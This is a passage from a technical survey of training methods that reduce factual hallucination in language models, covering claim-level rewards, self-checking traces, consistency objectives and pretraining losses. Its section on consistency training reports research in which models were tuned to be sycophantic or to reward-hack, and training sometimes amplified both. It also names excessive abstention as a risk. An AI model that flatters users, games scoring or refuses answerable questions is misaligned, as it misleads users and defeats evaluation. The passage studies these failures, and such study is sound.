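Basing the penalties on $x_0$ and $y_0$ implies a confidence target, although Gui and colleagues say it frees the developer from choosing arbitrary penalties. Answering increases the expected reward when $p\,y_0>(1-p)\,x_0$, or $p>x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. On the test questions from the training dataset, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 59.2% of the time and wrong 16.3%, which gives a target of roughly 78%. The three-valued reward from the previous section has a target of 50%, so some of *FaithRL*'s advantage over it may come from a stricter penalty.

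These are average results on three sets of questions, to which the researchers had added unanswerable versions where needed by removing a document.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / false | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% / 30.4% | 67.8% / 16.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 80.7% / 16.1% | 82.8% / 14.4% |
| Three-valued reward | 81.2% / 13.1% | 82.2% / 9.3% |
| *FaithRL* | 84.3% / 9.8% | 82.4% / 7.3% |

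For the Qwen model, the new outcome reward without step weights gave 79.8% correct answers and 8.8% false ones. Adding the step weights raised correct answers by 2.6 points and cut false ones by 1.5 points, a modest but useful gain. The share of supported steps rose from 51% to 83% during training, but stayed about the same with the two simpler rewards.

The theory behind the method is weaker than its refusal proof implies. Gui and colleagues claim that rewarding only answers that use exactly the required evidence keeps refusals at a level that fits the model's ability. But on an answerable question, a refusal and a failed attempt both earn zero under that objective, so attempting is never worse than refusing, just as under a right-or-wrong reward. In practice, the penalty $-x_0$ discourages guessing. The method also needs annotated evidence for every training question, which open-ended requests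 rarely have.

### Rewards for single words

An error in a long answer may be a single date or figure. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, found that on average only 2.8% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions were hallucinated, although most groups of eight answers contained at least one error. Penalizing the whole answer therefore mostly penalizes correct words. Those words also appear in better answers, so the unwarranted penalties average out over enough samples, but they make training noisy.

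*BALTO* checks each claim against supplied documents and then marks the smallest part responsible for any error. If an answer reports an 11.4% fall in revenue and the true figure is different, only the tokens of "11.4%" count as wrong. If an answer contains $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } t \text{ is wrong,}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if } t \text{ belongs to a supported claim,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

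In the Lund biography, "Uppsala" and "1958" would get −1 each, because *BALTO* treats unsupported claims as errors. If each is one token and the supported claims contain twenty tokens, each of those gets +0.1. The total is zero, so making the answer longer or shorter does not raise it. An answer without errors produces no update.

The researchers tuned Qwen3-8B on three datasets and measured the share of answers with no hallucination. That share rose from 68% to 98% on questions with conflicting evidence, from 40% to 98% on RAGTruth, a collection of tasks with supplied documents, and from 35% to 93% on the financial questions. On the financial questions, the share was 82% when they penalised whole claims instead of the smallest wrong parts, and 78% when they removed the positive advantages, which also made the answers less informative.

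The answers still lost content, and on the financial questions their informativeness fell to 58% of the untuned model's. Li, Guo and colleagues calculate a combined score by multiplying informativeness by the share of clean answers. *BALTO* beat every other training method they tried on this score. But for the smaller Qwen3-4B, the untuned model scored higher than *BALTO* on RAGTruth (62 against 53) and on the financial questions (57 against 37). The combined score favors the untuned model, whose informativeness is 100% by definition, but a developer who valued informativeness and clean answers equally might reasonably leave Qwen3-4B untuned.

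### Teaching a model to check itself

A verifier used in training is no longer available when a user asks a question. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, try to teach the model to keep checking itself after training. Their method, VeriFY, uses instruction tuning on worked examples of self-checking, called traces.

To build a trace, the researchers have the model answer a trivia question. A stronger model then writes a related question that probes the answer, such as by rephrasing it, drawing out a consequence or changing the time. The first model answers the new question without seeing its earlier reply, then answers the original question again, this time seeing the new question and its answer. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the trace ends with the answer. If not, it ends with an abstention. The researchers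 keep only traces in which the first answer was right and the judge found agreement, or the first answer was wrong and the judge found a conflict.

Many traces contain false answers, and ordinary instruction tuning would make those more probable. Altinisik and colleagues therefore remove them from the loss. If $H_j$ is 1 when stage $j$ of the trace contains a false answer and 0 otherwise, the loss is

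$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\;\sum_{t\in s_j}\log p_\theta(t\mid \text{everything before } t),$$

where $s_j$ is the set of tokens in stage $j$. The false answer stays in the context, so the model can learn how to respond to it without learning to write it. Reference answers settle which replies to the original question are false, and two judge models settle the rest.

The researchers trained on TriviaQA and compared VeriFY with knowledge probing, which trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. The table shows right and wrong answers as shares of all test questions.

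| Training | Gemma-2-2B: right / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% / 40.8% | 67.1% / 32.2% | 79.9% / 14.8% |
| Knowledge probing | 46.6% / 13.2% | 52.9% / 7.9% | 70.2% / 9.5% |
| VeriFY, nothing masked | 49.3% / 13.2% | 59.3% / 8.9% | 73.8% / 10.4% |
| VeriFY, false answers masked | 54.4% / 17.5% | 60.9% / 9.8% | 75.0% / 10.1% |

VeriFY keeps more correct answers than knowledge probing but usually gives a few more wrong ones too. The clearest gain is for Gemma-2-2B without masking, which made the same number of errors as with knowledge probing but gave 2.7 points more correct answers.

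Masking seems to protect right answers more than it prevents wrong ones, which isn't quite the effect its rationale suggests. On four of the six small and mid-sized models, the version trained on its own false answers made fewer errors than the masked version. The unmasked version also abstained more, perhaps because it had learned to write wrong first answers and then reject them.

VeriFY uses outside evidence only while the developer prepares the traces. Afterwards, the model compares its answers with each other, so it can't detect a false answer that it gives consistently.

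### Errors, gaps and costs in the check

Claim checkers have had little human review. Li, Guo and colleagues had annotators review their verifier on 90 answers. It caught 92% of the hallucinated claims, but 19% of the claims it flagged were not hallucinated. To see how such errors affect training, the researchers corrupted the labels on the financial questions. Marking 20% of the hallucinated tokens as supported lowered the share of clean answers from 93% to 88%, and marking 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated lowered it to 77%. They conclude that false alarms do more harm, but the second test also introduced many more wrong labels, because supported tokens are far more common than hallucinated ones.

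False alarms matter especially for a binary reward, because a single one fails the whole answer. If a verifier wrongly flagged 2% of true claims as contradicted, with independent errors, an answer with thirty true claims would fail about 45% of the time, and one with three about 6% of the time. The model would then learn to give short answers even on subjects where it is accurate.

Claims with no retrievable evidence are a different problem, and every solution has a drawback. VeriScore and *BALTO* count such claims as errors, which discourages true statements about obscure subjects. The binary reward doesn't penalize them, so a model can invent a post in Uppsala for Lund as long as no stored page gives the place where Lund taught. A fair number of claims may go unchecked in this way, because Chen, Asai and colleagues found their pages by searching for a reference answer, and those pages may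 not cover what the model being trained says. Li, Wang and colleagues leave unverifiable claims out of both the checklist and the truth model's training data, so the truth model's judgments of them are guesses.

Checking also takes a great deal of computing. The original VeriScore needed about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running requests in parallel, but the verifier used 32 H100 graphics processors, in addition to 40 for training. The binary reward was two to four times faster than checking claims with VeriScore because it read the whole answer at once. The checklist method takes 20 hours to prepare and then spends 127 seconds per training step on rewards, compared with 1,056 seconds for live FActScore checks. *FaithRL* adds only about 14% to the total processor time. Gui and colleagues attribute this low overhead mainly to reusing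 stored computations and running verification requests in parallel.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) objects that such methods depend too heavily on external knowledge and give little insight into how errors arise during reasoning. *FaithRL* partly addresses the second complaint, but only where someone has already listed the evidence.

The reported gains were also measured largely by automatic graders that work much like the verifiers used in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and grading, which reduces the risk that their model had only learned to satisfy one verifier, but both systems split answers into claims and searched the web. They considered human checking too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer. At that price, checking a sample of 500 answers would cost about $2,000, which seems affordable for a project that used 32 processors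 for the verifier alone.

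## The view that training should score related answers together

Checking claims against documents is slow and can't settle claims that no document covers. A contradiction can reveal an error without documents. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked in English and Sydney when asked in Swahili. Someone who knows no geography can compare the two answers and tell that at least one must be false.

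In the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that standard training can't use such evidence because it judges each answer alone. The likelihood loss compares an answer with a reference answer to the same prompt, and a reward depends on one prompt and one response. They trace several failures to this, including confident errors, gaps in logic and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong).

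Pres and colleagues accept that scoring each answer separately during training could in principle make a model consistent, because a model that answered every question correctly would never contradict itself. This would require a flexible enough model and broad enough training data. But they think developers have nearly used up the text they can easily obtain, and models still contradict themselves.

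### An objective for several answers

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be related prompts and let $y_i$ be the model's answer to $x_i$. A consistency function $\phi$ scores the whole set, and the objective is its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\,\dots,\,y_n\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big].$$

In the simplest case, $\phi$ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not, so its expected value is minus the probability of a contradiction. The rule behind $\phi$ has the form "if the prompts stand in relation $R$, the answers must stand in relation $S$". In the Australian example, $R$ holds when one prompt translates the other, and $S$ holds when both answers name the same city. Someone has to choose the relations and collect the prompts, but Pres and colleagues argue that a language model can do much of this, because judging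 whether two answers agree is easier than writing a correct one.

They give three ways to combine $\phi$ with an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, written here as a quantity to maximise. A hard constraint maximises $\mathcal{L}$ over only those models that never break the rule. Gradient-based training can't easily enforce this, so in practice a system discards inconsistent answers as it generates them. An added penalty maximises $\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency, and a developer can optimise it by reinforcement learning with $\phi$ as the reward. The remaining method, projection, is

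$$\max_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\min_{q\in Q}D(q\,\|\,p_\theta)\Big],$$

where $Q$ contains every distribution over sets of answers that never breaks the rule. (The paper prints a plus sign before the divergence, but its explanation requires a minus.)

The projection has a simple solution. Suppose the model's answers obey the rule with probability $c$, and let $p_C$ be the model's distribution restricted to consistent sets of answers and divided by $c$. For any $q$ in $Q$,

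$$D(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=D(q\,\|\,p_C)-\log c,$$

so the nearest consistent distribution is $p_C$ and the penalty is $-\log c$. Projection therefore removes the contradictions and keeps the model's relative preferences among everything else. Most published methods approximate one round of this by sampling answers, keeping the consistent ones and tuning the model on them.

### Matching answers with verdicts

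Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method of this kind in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They noticed that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7+8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. They call the request for an answer the generator query and the request for a verdict the validator query. A model that approved everything would always count as consistent, so the test randomises which verdict is the consistent one. For trivia, the model writes one correct and one misleading answer, then has to pick the correct one when given both in random order. Averaged over several tasks, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%.

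The researchers then tuned Alpaca-30B on the pairs in which answer and verdict agreed, using the ordinary likelihood loss and no labels. They repeated this for three rounds. For comparison, they tuned a copy on all the pairs. The table shows two of the six tasks. In the planning task, the model has to change one number in an equation to reach a new total.

| | Untuned | All pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
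|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, consistency | 79.9% | 74.8% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Trivia, correct answers | 66.3% | 68.4% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Planning, consistency | 71.2% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Planning, correct answers | 44.1% | 43.4% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |

On trivia, the task closest to factual hallucination, consistency rose by more than 16 points and accuracy by about one point, a smaller accuracy gain than with unfiltered pairs. On planning, accuracy rose by 19 points in the first round but fell by most of that amount in the third. Consistency stayed at 97%, so the drop could not have been detected from consistency scores alone.

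Li, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the gains to filtering. If a model's answers and its verdicts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer the model approves is right about 84% of the time. If both rely on the same mistaken belief, approval doesn't make the answer any more likely to be right. On trivia, the consistent examples were only about 10% more accurate than the inconsistent ones, which suggests many shared errors.

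### Two claims that cannot both be true

When two claims conflict, a training method needs a rule for choosing which to keep. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to claim A and 0.9 to claim B, and the two cannot both be true. Multiplying the probabilities gives a weight for each combination of true and false.

| Claim A | Claim B | Weight | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | No |
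| True | False | 0.06 | Yes |
| False | True | 0.36 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.04 | Yes |

The contradictory combination has the largest weight. Of the remaining combinations, "B only" has by far the largest, so training keeps B and drops A.

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this calculation in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. The model starts from a seed claim, which it may write itself, and generates further claims that the seed implies or contradicts. It then estimates the probability that each claim is true. A program picks the most probable combination of truth values consistent with the implications and contradictions, and the developer tunes the model on the claims labeled true. For fact-checking, the developer can also use the claims labeled false, with "False" as the target answer.

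Now suppose that B is false and A is true. Before training, the model accepted both claims and was right about one. Afterwards it accepts B and rejects A, so it is wrong about both. Training has also removed the contradiction that could have alerted someone to the error. The original probabilities add up to 1.5, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims can add up to at most 1. The model must therefore have been overconfident about at least one claim, but we can't tell which from the sum.

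Adding more claims can correct the choice of seed. Akyürek and colleagues keep a seed only if its odds exceed the product of the odds of the conflicting claims that the model rates as more likely true than false. A conflict also arises when the model rates something the seed implies as more likely false than true. B has odds of 9 to 1 and A has odds of 1.5 to 1, so B is kept. If the model also gives a probability of 0.9 to another claim that contradicts B, the product is 13.5 and B is dropped. Claims that agree with the seed make no difference, because they keep the same truth value whether the seed is true or false. A false seed is therefore kept at any probability above one half if the model also rates its consequences as more likely true than false.

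Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method helps under two conditions. The model must answer the seed questions correctly with probability at least $p^*$, and seeing a correct related answer must multiply its chance of answering the new question correctly by at least $1/p^*$ on average. For example, if seed answers are right 80% of the time, a correct one must raise a 40% chance to at least 50%. Then, even if the model never answers the new question correctly after a wrong seed answer, its overall chance is at least $0.8\times 50\% = 40\%$, the same as before. The guarantee fails for subjects on which the model's seed answers are mostly wrong.

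They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known subjects.

| Training without labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, four worked examples in the prompt | 71.7% |
| Seeds only, labelled by the model | 80.0% |
| Seeds and related claims, no consistency check | 77.5% |
| Seeds and related claims, with the check | 83.5% |

The consistency check adds six points to training on related claims, which is good evidence that resolving contradictions helps. But training on the seed claims alone produces most of the total gain, and results varied by several points between runs, so the advantage over seed claims alone is uncertain. The model also makes mistakes about which claims follow from others. In a separate set of runs, adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.3%, and accuracy rose to 85.5% only when the model double-checked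 each relation first.

### Logic as a loss

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, put the weights directly into a loss instead of picking the heaviest combination. For a logical rule $\alpha$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)=-\log\sum_{z\text{ obeys }\alpha}\;\prod_{j:\,z_j=\text{true}}p_j\prod_{j:\,z_j=\text{false}}(1-p_j),$$

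where $z$ assigns a truth value to each claim and $p_j$ is the model's probability that claim $j$ is true. The sum is the total weight of the allowed combinations, so this is the projection penalty $-\log c$ from above. In the two-claim example, $c$ is 0.46. A small training step on the claims' log-odds lowers both, but A's about four times as fast as B's, so this loss also favours the more confident claim.

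The researchers give the example of the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. A model can satisfy this rule by learning that daffodils are mortal or by denying that they are flowers, so the researchers warn that the loss can harm factual accuracy. To prevent this, they add the known fact that a daffodil is a flower. Both statements must then be true, and the loss becomes $-\log p_1-\log p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of "flower" and "mortal". This is the ordinary likelihood loss on the fact and its consequence, so once the facts come from a trusted source, the logic mainly supplies extra training examples.

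The researchers tuned Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about 7 subjects and tested it on 85 others. $F_1$ is an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and a model that calls everything false scores 0. Consistency is the share of rules that the model's answers follow, counting only rules whose condition the model labels true.

| Facts used in training | Ordinary tuning: $F_1$ / consistency | Logic loss: $F_1$ / consistency |
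|---|---|---|
| Conditions only, such as "is a flower" | 0.03 / 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.98 |

The untuned model scored 0.81 and 0.83. The logic loss helps greatly when the model sees the conditions and must infer the consequences, but with 10% of all facts, ordinary tuning is already slightly more accurate. The first row also shows that consistency can be a misleading measure. The model with an $F_1$ of 0.03 had learned to call almost everything false, yet it still followed 72% of the rules that applied.

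### Agreement across languages

The 2026 method of Liu and colleagues applies the idea to knowledge questions in 26 languages. For each prompt $x$, let $\rho(y\mid x)$ be the original model's probability for an answer, and let $\tilde\rho(y\mid x)$ be its probability for the same answer when the question is in the other language. The objective rewards agreement with $\tilde\rho$ and penalises movement away from $\rho$, like the penalty in RLHF. Its solution is

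$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,\tilde\rho(y\mid x)^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the other language. The researchers call their training method direct consistency optimization (DCO), because it fits the model to this formula directly, much as DPO avoids reinforcement learning.

The formula favours the language in which the model is more confident. Suppose the model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40% in English, but Canberra 10% and Sydney 90% in Swahili. At $\beta=1$ the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the tuned model answers "Sydney" 86% of the time in both languages. Developers can weight the languages unequally, which helps if they already know which one is more reliable.

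The next table shows changes in percentage points on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many languages. Each cell gives consistency, accuracy in English and accuracy in the other languages.

| Model | DCO, no correct answers supplied | DPO with correct answers | DCO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +10.6 / +4.0 / +9.6 | +12.3 / +7.8 / +13.9 | +13.1 / +7.6 / +13.5 |
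| Gemma-3-12B | +6.5 / +0.9 / +2.5 | +6.5 / +1.8 / +3.4 | +10.2 / +1.2 / +2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.7 / +0.4 / +1.3 | +3.0 / +2.7 / +4.2 | +4.4 / +2.8 / +4.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +5.3 / +0.5 / +0.5 | +1.3 / +2.5 / +2.5 | +3.1 / +2.7 / +2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 / +7.5 / +7.6 | +10.1 / +8.0 / +8.8 | +13.8 / +7.3 / +8.9 |

Training for agreement alone, using DCO without correct answers, made all five models more accurate, but DPO with correct answers improved accuracy more in every case. For Aya, DPO improved accuracy five times as much but consistency only about a quarter as much. When both methods had correct answers, their accuracy gains differed by less than a point, and DCO made the models more consistent than DPO did.

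### Falsehoods that agree

The main objection to this view is that a set of false statements can be perfectly consistent. Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday, as in the earlier sections, and gives 3 July a probability of 2%, with the rest spread evenly over the other dates. Training samples two answers to the question and requires the same date in both. By the projection formula, each date's new probability is proportional to the square of its old one. If the model fully learns this distribution each time, 3 July rises to 13% after one round, 89% after two and practically 100% after three. The model then gives the same false date almost every time, though it began as a weak guess.

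The outcome is better if the model sometimes abstains. If "I don't know" starts at 5% of responses, 3 July at 2% and the other dates share the rest, abstention reaches about 97% after two rounds, because it began as the most common single response. Consistency training could therefore reduce invented facts in a model that already abstains more often than it gives any one guess. It could also make the model abstain too often, since a model that always abstains never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues mention this excessive caution as a risk.

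They reply to the objection by saying that developers should use consistency alongside an outside signal, not in place of one. In the two-claim example, a trusted source that confirms A would force the method to drop B, whatever the model's confidence. The supervised version of deductive closure training uses an outside signal by fixing the seeds as true. Pres and colleagues also count the Brier-score rewards from an earlier section as a form of self-consistency, though they note that these rewards require outside knowledge of which answers are right.

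The reply holds only if the outside signal covers the claims in dispute. Pres and colleagues suggest, among other ordinary objectives, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which limits drift but doesn't indicate whether B is true. If a developer has checked A or B, the check settles the conflict, and training for consistency can then spread the correction to related claims. If nobody has checked either claim, the method still depends on the model's relative confidence in A and B.

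### When training amplifies agreement with the user

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when a model's fault is stable. They tuned open models to show one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To create sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to problems about greatest common divisors. They then presented wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6), so a model that confirmed one would be stating a falsehood.

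Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. One method, which trains a model's internal activations to match on neutral and leading versions of a prompt, raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 points on average. The same method lowered reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 points. The researchers suggest that the sycophantic models' replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise that stays the same when the prompt is reworded, while reward hacking took many forms. By the same reasoning, a widely shared misconception should be harder to remove than a date the model makes up afresh each time.

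Ordinary training on the model's own unselected answers barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points). Having the model revise its answers before training on them raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Selecting answers with a separate reward model also increased it, so using an outside signal does not prevent the increase if that signal favours agreeable answers over true ones.

These results apply most clearly to models that were already sycophantic. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on Llama base models, but the average change on the instruction-tuned versions was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani note that earlier work reduced sycophancy when it started from ordinary aligned models, whose answers to neutral prompts were usually sound. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, also reduced sycophancy in five open models of 4 to 27 billion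 parameters. The method strengthens whatever the model does on the neutral prompt, so a developer needs to check those answers before training.

None of these studies applied consistency training to a leading commercial model. Africa and Mani trained the largest models, which had 70 billion parameters, but had enough computing power for only one run of each configuration. In those exploratory runs, consistency training amplified reward hacking instead of reducing it as it had in smaller models, so results from small models may not predict what happens in much larger ones. Africa and Mani suspect that the leading developers already see such effects in their internal tests.

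## The view that pretraining itself needs a different objective

Instruction tuning, preference tuning and most of the rewards in the previous sections start from a finished base model. Some researchers argue that this is too late, because a model learns false associations while it learns to predict text, and later steps only reweight them. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *PretrainRL*. They asked a base model what Yungay is the capital of, and the right answer (Yungay Province) ranked 29th among its 50 most probable answers, with a probability of about $5.6\times10^{-33}$. By the formula for the ideal tuned model, the reward for this answer would have to be about $74\beta$ higher than the reward for an almost certain wrong answer to make the two equally probable. A method that samples the model's own answers would in practice never find the right answer.

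Liu and colleagues blame uneven repetition in the corpus. Suppose 1,000 sentences describe Brand A's shoes as red for every one that describes Brand B's shoes as blue. A model may then learn that shoes are red, whatever the brand. The paper overstates this incentive by leaving the logarithms out of the training objective. The real loss heavily penalises a model that rules out "blue", but a model that gives "blue" a probability of 1/1001 whatever the brand has an average loss only about 0.008 higher per sentence than one that has learned both facts. If its capacity is limited, it can lower its loss more by learning other things.

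### Earlier changes to the loss

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato and colleagues (2015) used the name "exposure bias" for a mismatch between next-token training and generation. During training, the model continues correct text, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. They gradually shifted training from the next-token loss to $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}[R(y)]$, where $y$ is a whole text that the model writes and $R$ measures its overlap with a reference. This improved translations and summaries, but they did not measure factual errors. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) found that a similar objective reduced hallucinated translations of unfamiliar kinds of text.

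Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) added a penalty for unwanted tokens in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*:

$$-\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-P_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big).$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of unwanted tokens at position $t$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. They filled $C_t$ with tokens that had already appeared in the text, which greatly reduced repetition, but they did not test factual accuracy either. *PRISM*, from the section on preference data, uses the same $-\log(1-p)$ term to penalize doubtful claims. To use this term against falsehoods, a developer needs invalid examples and has to know which of their tokens are false.

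Loss truncation removes training examples instead. The likelihood loss grows without limit as the probability of a training text approaches zero, so a model must give some probability even to bad references, such as a headline with a detail that the article lacks. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, first train normally and then drop the fraction $c$ of examples with the highest loss:

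$$\frac{1}{(1-c)N}\sum_{x:\;\ell_\theta(x)\le q}\ell_\theta(x),$$

where $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $q$ is the cutoff that leaves a share $1-c$ of them. Human raters judged the resulting headlines as factually accurate as the human-written ones. This works when the source text is available, because a detail missing from the article is hard to predict. In ordinary pretraining, a true but rare fact is just as hard to predict, and truncation would discard it too.

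In *I Don't Know* (2024), Cohen and colleagues add a new token $u$ to the vocabulary, meaning "I don't know", and continue training existing models on ordinary text. Part of the target probability moves from the true next token to $u$:

$$-(1-\lambda_t)\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\lambda_t\log P_\theta(u\mid x_{<t}),\qquad \lambda_t=\Pi\left(1-\frac{P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\max_v P_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})}\right).$$

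The constant $\Pi$, set to 0.5, limits how much probability can move. If the model's top choice is correct, $\lambda_t$ is zero and the loss is the usual one. The method needs no labels for uncertainty, because the training text shows when the model's top choice was wrong. On tests of factual recall, the models expressed uncertainty in many cases where they had previously made mistakes, and lost only a little of their knowledge.

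The loss penalises a model more for ranking a wrong token above the right one than for lacking information. Suppose a model assigns 2% probability to 3 July and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates. If the true birthday is one of those other dates, $\lambda_t$ is about 0.43. If the model assigns all 365 dates the same probability, $\lambda_t$ is zero, even though the model has no information about the person's birthday.

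### Errors in writing and errors in learning

Yann LeCun argues against generating text one token at a time because errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer is entirely right only about 13% of the time. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reply that this calculation assumes a model that predicts the next token well whenever the text so far is correct. Such a model may have learned the task and failed only in carrying it out, in which case a program that checks its steps and backtracks might fix the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan investigate whether training on correct text can stop a model from learning the task.

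They tested this with a path-finding puzzle. Several paths lead outwards from a start node, and the goal is the last node of one of them. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model must write the nodes in between. An easy method is to trace the path back from the goal and then write it in reverse.

Next-token training offers an easier way to predict most of the answer. When the model predicts the fourth node, it sees the correct third node and only has to look up which node comes next. This shortcut works for every node except the first one after the start, where the model must choose between the paths. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn the full method only from predicting that one node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is too little to learn from, since the model gets the first node right only if it carries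 out every step of the backward search correctly.

They trained two transformers (GPT-2 and a smaller one) and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 puzzles. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly but chose the first node at random on new puzzles of the same shape, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

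Two changes helped. "Teacherless" training replaced the correct nodes in the input with a blank marker, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. This solved some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the model could not fit the training data. Writing the path in reverse, from goal to start, worked much better while keeping the next-token loss, even for models trained from scratch. The failure therefore comes from the combination of the loss and the order of the text. A model that writes out its reasoning could avoid it by tracing the path backwards first.

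The experiment measured planning and had no factual questions. Recalling a birthday requires no planning, so neither change would help a model whose training data didn't include the date.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a milder change that works with ordinary text. The model still sees the correct text so far and still writes one token at a time, but during training, extra layers also predict later tokens:

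$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_n\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P_\theta^{(k)}(x_{n+k}\mid x_{\le n})\right].$$

Here $K$ is the number of tokens predicted at each position $n$, and $P^{(k)}_\theta$ is the prediction for the token $k$ places ahead. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 among the models trained this way. That model gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so multi-token prediction does not stop a model from inventing facts.

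Multi-token prediction can even encourage a model to invent steps. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. With next-token training, the model learned only the steps it had seen. When it was also trained to predict two steps ahead, it began to favour A→D, a step that never occurred in training. Both C and D lead to E, so learning that A eventually leads to E strengthened the links from A to both of them. Miao and Kearns's bigram models made similar errors, joining half of one true statement to half of another.

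Their remedy is an extra loss on the model's internal state, the list of numbers that summarises the text so far. When the model predicts $k$ tokens ahead, the extra layer produces a guess $\hat h_{n,k}$ at a future state. The loss adds $\lVert\hat h_{n,k}-h_{n+k-1}\rVert^2$, where $h_{n+k-1}$ is the state the model reaches after reading the true intermediate tokens. A second term, with the same weight, pulls the guess towards the internal representation of the target token. The researchers tested this on routes through two 100-node maps. They measured the probability of one illegal shortcut towards a later point on the route, and the total probability of all legal steps.

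| Training | Random map: shortcut / legal steps | Street-like map: shortcut / legal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.0027% / 99.5% | 0.0022% / 99.8% |
| Four tokens | 0.0104% / 98.5% | 0.0133% / 98.9% |
| Four tokens, with the extra losses | 0.0063% / 99.0% | 0.0082% / 99.4% |

The extra losses prevent some of the illegal steps that multi-token prediction adds, but the ordinary next-token model still takes the fewest. The new method did better on real taxi routes in Manhattan, where it raised the share of valid routes from 99.3% to 99.8%, and from 69.2% to 73.3% when the researchers forced occasional detours. Zhong and colleagues call illegal steps "structural hallucinations", but they did not measure false statements about the world and acknowledge that they have not fully explored open-ended language.

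### A judge for pretraining text

Self-Improving Pretraining, a more radical proposal from Meta, trains a model to write whole passages instead of predicting one token at a time. It is now part of a longer paper, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split each document into a prefix and the next 128 tokens. The new model writes several continuations of the prefix, an existing tuned model judges them, and the new model learns from those judgments.

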